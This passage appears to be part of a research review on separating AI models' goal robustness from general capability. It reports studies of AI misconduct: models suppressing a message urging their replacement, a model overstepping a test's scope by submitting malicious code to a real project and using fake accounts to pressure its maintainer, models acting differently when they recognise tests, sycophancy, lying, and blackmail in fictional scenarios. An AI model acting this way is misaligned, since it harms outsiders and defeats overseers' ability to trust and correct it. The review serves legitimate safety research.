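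Another approach is to compare a model with itself. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, placed 23 language models in 11 scenarios that gave them an opportunity to act against people's wishes. In one, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. The researchers varied 12 features of the scenarios independently, such as whether the model's stated goal conflicted with the company's, and collected more than 600,000 samples. They then fitted

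log-odds of unsanctioned action = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Each F is a feature and each c is its effect. When one fit combined several models or scenarios, b took a separate value for every pair of model and scenario. b therefore absorbs whatever makes a given model more or less likely to act in a given scenario, including general skill, and each c shows how the same model's behaviour changes when one feature changes. This controls for capability better than comparing raw rates, provided that skill affects both versions of a scenario equally.

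The most consistent trend was that more capable models responded more strongly to a conflict between goals, though individual models varied a lot. The six features that would matter to a strategic agent, including goal conflict and the threat of replacement, did not become more influential overall as capability rose. The researchers are more confident in their results for single models than in these trends.

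Even here, capability may explain part of the result. A model can respond to a conflict only if it notices one, and more capable models probably read a long scenario more accurately. A weak model that overlooked the conflict would behave the same in both versions and seem to have safer goals. Researchers could check for this by asking each model afterwards what its instructions were and whether the company's plans conflicted with them.

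### Newer models that recognize tests

A security incident at UK AISI led to a comparison of eight recent models. In July 2026, the institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 hacking challenges with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI found no real-world harm.

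Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools, starting just before the model submitted the code. They edited the summary of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With only about four of these statements, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and harm someone. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

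This controls for one kind of inability. A model that answers correctly when asked knows enough to stay within the rules, so a failure to recognize the victim as real can't fully explain the attack. Five other models also attacked in cases where they said the attack would harm real people. The mismatch between answers and actions depends somewhat on the wording of the question, however. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch.

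Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it cited a project file with instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers also use such files. It made invalid arguments like this more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of general capability does not explain them. The arguments that the researchers classed as invalid always favoured continuing the task. The researchers suspect that training rewarded reasoning that let the model finish its task, but they had no access to the training data and call their evidence indirect.

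To find out how common the behaviour was, they ran the models in 100 simulated hacking challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason that appeared in its written reasoning when it did not:

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attempting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
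| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

These raw rates can be misleading because they don't account for why a model held back. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it met or expected obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. A more capable model with the same goals would overcome some of those obstacles and attack more often. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why the rate rose with capability from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. The rate for Opus 4.8 is probably too low for another reason, since the model ran out of space for its reasoning in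 153 of 200 runs.

Capability cannot explain the fall after Mythos 5 in the same way, because the later Claude models rejected the attack as wrong instead of failing at it. They may have been trained better, or they may have recognized the test. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models mentioned this much more often and were better at identifying the test's purpose when asked. A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test may behave differently in ordinary use, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the fall to better alignment.

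If a newer model had the same 60% inclination to attack as Mythos 5 but never attacked when it recognized a test, it would have to recognize the test in about 98% of runs to bring its attack rate down to 1%. If it recognized only half of the tests, its rate would still be 30%, and the rest of the fall to 1% would need another cause. Researchers can compare these figures with how often a model mentions being tested, although a model might recognize a test without writing this down.

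A different kind of awareness could raise the rates instead. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. A model that believes nobody real is involved may be more willing to attack, so GPT-6 Astra's 32% rate could overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. The attacks were still outside the scope it had been given. Together, the two kinds of awareness could exaggerate both the rise across OpenAI's models and the fall across Anthropic's.

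A study of excess goal robustness in such models would therefore have to measure how often each model recognizes tests and include that rate in the fit alongside capability. This will work only if some models of similar capability differ in that rate. If recognition rises with capability, the fit cannot separate their effects, and a baseline drawn through the stronger models will count behaviour that depends on being tested as an ordinary benefit of capability.

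## Whether a gain explained by capability counts as an improvement in goals

Suppose a laboratory finds that its larger models pursue the intended goal more often, but only as often as their capability predicts. Under the baseline from the worked example, a small model would pursue the intended goal in 57% of competent episodes and a large one in 79%, and the excess would be zero for both. Whether the large model's goals are better depends partly on facts about the model and partly on what the laboratory wants to know.

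### Fewer failures

A user of the large model sees it pursue a wrong goal in 21 of every 100 competent episodes instead of 43. That user benefits equally whether or not a fitted line predicted the improvement.

Miller and colleagues take a similar view of accuracy. They say robustness can mean either performance on OOD data or the gap between ID and OOD performance. Where models follow a line, better ID performance reliably brings better OOD performance, so improving ID accuracy also makes models more robust in the first sense. Someone choosing a model for unfamiliar conditions can then take the one with the highest ID accuracy.

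They add that researchers whose new technique raises OOD accuracy only by raising ID accuracy should compare it with the best existing ways of raising ID accuracy, such as better architectures or training schedules. Researchers who claim that a technique improves robustness as something distinct from accuracy have to show that it puts models above the line. By this standard, a developer whose large model is on the line can claim fewer failures but not a new method for improving goals.

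### The safetywashing argument

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) object to calling such gains safety progress. The title refers to presenting an improvement in general capability as an advance in safety. To find which benchmarks allow this, they calculated how closely safety scores correlate with capability.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores along which the models differ most. A model's capability score is

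w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where each z is a rescaled benchmark score and each w is its weight. This single number captured 70.8% of the variation in the models' benchmark results. Finally, they calculated the Spearman correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, with safety scores arranged so that higher is safer. A Spearman correlation compares rankings: it is 100% if the most capable models are also the safest, in exactly the same order, and −100% if the order is reversed.

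| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
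| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. About half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability, so a developer could raise those scores just by training a larger model.

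Their analysis of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, is the closest parallel to an excess over a baseline. A common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of two terms (lower is better):

Brier score = E[(p − c)²] + E[p(1 − p)]

Here c is the model's confidence, p is how often it is right at that level of confidence, and E is the average over its answers. Only the first term measures calibration. Suppose one model is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence, and another is right 95% of the time and always states 90%. The first is perfectly calibrated, but the slightly miscalibrated second model has a lower (better) Brier score, 0.05 compared with 0.21, because its higher accuracy shrinks the second term. Among language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

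Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers report how strongly new safety benchmarks correlate with capability, and design benchmarks for which this correlation is low. They ask developers not to claim better safety unless safety has improved more than it would from capability gains alone. They prefer to build the control into the benchmark because researchers tend to stop using optional corrections. They note that early research on corrupted images used measures that controlled for capability, but later work gradually abandoned them. Excess goal robustness is also an optional correction, which a developer with an impressive raw score would have little reason to report.

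None of the study's benchmarks separates a proxy from the intended goal, so the study is not direct evidence about goal misgeneralization. It lists the distinction between goal and capability misgeneralization among "dubious intuitive arguments" for alignment research, because verbal distinctions predicted the measured correlations poorly. But its results hint at a similar distinction. As capability increased, scores improved on ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, but got worse on MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test, which measure how models tend to behave.

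Their argument is also narrower than the word "safetywashing" suggests. They expect that a property that follows capability will improve in future models, and conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that greater capability won't solve. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the paper, describes the ideal as training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. If a developer achieved this for goals, all its models could lie on the baseline with an excess of zero. An excess of zero is therefore compatible with both neglecting the problem and solving it very successfully.

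### Replies and later measurements

In a comment on the summary, a reader called shash42 pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer and newer models have usually had more safety training, so a correlation between safety and capability may reflect that extra training. A co-author of the paper, adamk, agreed that the correlations don't establish a causal link and that they depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks, but defended them as a starting point for asking which problems will persist with scale.

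Another reader, nostalgebraist, asked what the paper meant by a benchmark's "slope", which it mentions alongside correlation. They suggested reporting either the correlation together with how much scores vary between models, or only the slope, which is how much the score rises with capability. If every model scored between 80% and 81% on a safety test, the scores could correlate perfectly with capability, but the gain would be too small to advertise. For goals, too, only the slope shows how many failures greater capability removes.

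Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, designed a test to control for capability. They pressure a model to make a false statement, for instance in a press release, and separately ask it neutral questions to find out what it believes. A statement counts as a lie only if it contradicts the model's belief, so false statements made from ignorance don't count. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with the accuracy of the models' beliefs and −59.9% with the models' honesty.

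The second figure may still partly reflect capability. The honesty score is the share of questions on which a model doesn't lie, including those on which it has no consistent belief. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief on 60% of the questions and a large one on 90%, and each lies on half of those. The small model scores 70% and the large one 55%, although they are equally inclined to lie. Dividing the number of lies by the number of questions on which the model has a consistent belief would fix this, just as the proxy share counts only competent episodes.

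Later reanalyses support the general finding but make individual correlations look less dependable. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks on the same safety topic. The exceptions were tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they refuse too much. Whether two benchmarks both used a language model as the grader was a better predictor of their similarity than whether they addressed the same concept. Desai and colleagues suggest that future work remove the first principal component from every benchmark. The remainder would be close to an excess over a capability baseline.

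Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show how much such results depend on the models tested. One of their tests measures how often a model avoids blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, this score correlated at −0.44 with a capability measure based on two knowledge tests, so more capable models seemed to behave worse. The correlation was +0.07 among 19 further models and −0.16 across all 40. The change could be due to chance, but a forecast based on the first 21 models would have been overconfident. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, models still differed considerably between developers. They stress that none of these relationships is causal, but the differences are a reason not to assume that one developer's baseline applies to another's models.

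### A better planner with the wrong goal

Ngo and colleagues warn that a better world model can make a planner more effective at pursuing a wrong goal. This warning is easiest to follow for an agent such as PlaNet, which chooses its actions using separate learned models. A transition model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and a reward model predicts the reward for each state. The agent generates many action sequences, uses the transition model to predict where each one leads, adds up the predicted rewards and refines its plan towards the best sequences.

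More experience of how the world works corrects an agent's transition model, but it doesn't correct a reward model that learned a proxy unless the agent also encounters situations where the proxy and the intended goal differ.

For example, imagine a planner in CoinRun whose reward model values the end wall and not the coin. It always chooses a plan that it expects to end at the wall. When its prediction is wrong, it ends up at the coin half the time and gets stuck otherwise:

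| | Weak transition model | Strong transition model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that are right | 60% | 95% |
| Ends at the wall | 60% | 95% |
| Ends at the coin | 20% | 2.5% |
| Gets stuck | 20% | 2.5% |
| Intended share of competent episodes | 25% | 2.6% |

The reward model is the same in both columns. The weak planner reached the coin only by mistake, and greater skill removed the mistakes.

If most models worked like this, the baseline would slope downwards. A laboratory that finds fewer wrong goals in its larger models therefore has evidence that this effect doesn't dominate in its test. But the remaining failures may be more serious, because a more capable model carries them out more competently. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, point out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help design weapons, which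 GPT-2 can't. In the example at the start of this section, wrong goals fell from 43 to 21 per 100 competent episodes, but total harm would still rise if the average failure became more than about twice as harmful. Few benchmarks could detect this, since only 36 of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish levels of severity.

Most current AI systems don't have separate transition and reward models, and Ngo and colleagues call it an open question how far such systems plan internally. *General agents contain world models* (2025) supports part of their argument. It proves that any agent able to achieve a wide range of long, multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that better performance requires a more accurate model. The proof shows that a more capable agent has better means of pursuing its goals, but not that those goals are wrong.

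Hägele and colleagues question a different premise, that a capable system will pursue one goal consistently. They note that language models have to learn both to act as optimizers and to follow human intentions, and that it is unclear which will prove more robust. They also report a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by how incoherently they behaved. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as more incoherent. These rankings are only impressions, but they don't fit the idea that a capable system consistently pursues a single goal.

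### Total effect and effect net of capability

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two quantities as one. Scale increases capability, which changes behaviour, and scale may also change behaviour in other ways. Capability is therefore a mediator of scale's effect on behaviour, meaning a variable on the path from cause to effect, but it is a confounder when a raw score is used to measure goals.

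Let s be the base-10 logarithm of model size, x the capability score and y the share of competent episodes that end at the intended goal. Suppose that

probit(x) = k + m · s

probit(y) = a + b · probit(x) + c · s

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

probit(y) = (a + bk) + (bm + c) · s

A tenfold increase in size has a total effect of bm + c, where bm is the part that passes through measured capability and c is the rest. The raw trend gives the total effect, and the trend in the excess gives c.

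In the worked example, the large model had 100 times as many parameters as the small one and its capability probit was 0.80 higher, so m is 0.40. With b = 0.8, the effects of a tenfold increase are:

| Large model | Through capability (bm) | Net of capability (c) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the baseline (79%) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Above the baseline (88%) | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The total effect is the right quantity for predicting how often a deployed model will fail. The net effect, c, shows whether scale improved the model's goals more than expected from its measured capability. If a laboratory reports only that c = 0, readers might conclude that scale doesn't help, even though wrong goals have halved. If it reports only the total effect, they may credit scale with an improvement in goals that would have followed from the same capability gained any other way.

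The estimate of c can be badly wrong if something else affects both capability and goals. Suppose that better training data improves both, and that size has no effect on goals at all. With q for data quality and all variables in suitable units,

capability = s + q and goal score = q

so the goal score equals capability minus s. A regression would give size a coefficient of −1 and suggest that scale makes goals worse. This happens because a small model can match a large one's capability only if it had better data, and the better data also improved its goals. Statisticians call this collider bias.

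Unrecorded safety training could distort the net effect in the same way, so shash42's objection applies to the excess as well as to raw correlations. A laboratory can largely avoid this problem by training all its models with the same methods on data of the same quality, but researchers comparing public models from different developers usually can't.

### When understanding the goal is a capability

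An agent often has to work out the intended goal, and more capable models may be better at this. Given a few levels in which the coin is in an unusual place, a large model might infer that the goal is to reach the coin, while a small model might not. Most people would call that an improvement in goals, but if the same understanding also raises the capability score, the regression attributes the improvement to capability and the excess is zero.

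Suppose 0.10 of the 0.32 that passes through capability comes from recognizing objects on the screen and 0.22 comes from working out that the coin matters. A broad capability index that reflects both would leave no excess. For the same models, defining capability more narrowly, as the score on a test of object recognition, would leave an excess of 0.22.

Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if a little tuning would make the model do the task well. This condition offers a way to decide whether the gain is an improvement in goals. If brief tuning gets the small model to go for the coin, it already had the necessary skill and failed because of its goals. The large model's better inference is then an improvement in goals, and controlling for it would remove the effect the laboratory is looking for. If tuning doesn't help, the small model lacked a capability. Reporting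 the excess against both a narrow and a broad measure would show how much the result depends on this choice.

But a model can understand a goal without pursuing it. In *Safetywashing*, more capable models recognized moral considerations better and were also more sycophantic. Researchers could measure understanding separately by asking each model what its instructions are meant to achieve, and then check whether its behaviour improves along with its answers.

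### Forecasting more capable systems

To predict how often a future model will pursue the wrong goal, a forecaster needs the total effect, and a gain on the baseline is good news. On the worked example's line, however, cutting wrong goals to 1% of competent episodes would require a model that fails the capability test only about 2 times in 10,000, and cutting them to 0.1% would require about 4 failures in a million. A problem that shrinks with capability may therefore remain serious for a long time, especially if people use the models more and give them more important tasks.

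The source of the gain matters when the next model differs from the last in more than size. If greater capability causes the gain, a model that becomes more capable through reinforcement learning, without getting larger, should show it too. If size causes the gain in some other way, that model won't show it. If the gain comes from safety training that happened to accompany capability, it will last only as long as developers keep up that training.

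The relationship with capability can also change direction. TruthfulQA scores first fell as models grew, because larger models repeated popular misconceptions more often, but later rose with scale. A line fitted to the early models would have predicted the wrong trend. adamk and colleagues think sycophancy may follow the same pattern.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that more capable systems could in principle misgeneralize in ways that less capable ones cannot. It finds little evidence that goal misgeneralization is currently a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI, and describes the evidence as mixed on whether the problem will become easier or harder to address. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that advances in capability could help AI systems pursue misaligned goals more effectively and deceive their overseers. A baseline fitted to weaker models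 includes no failures that only stronger models can produce, so forecasters can't use it to estimate how common those failures will be.
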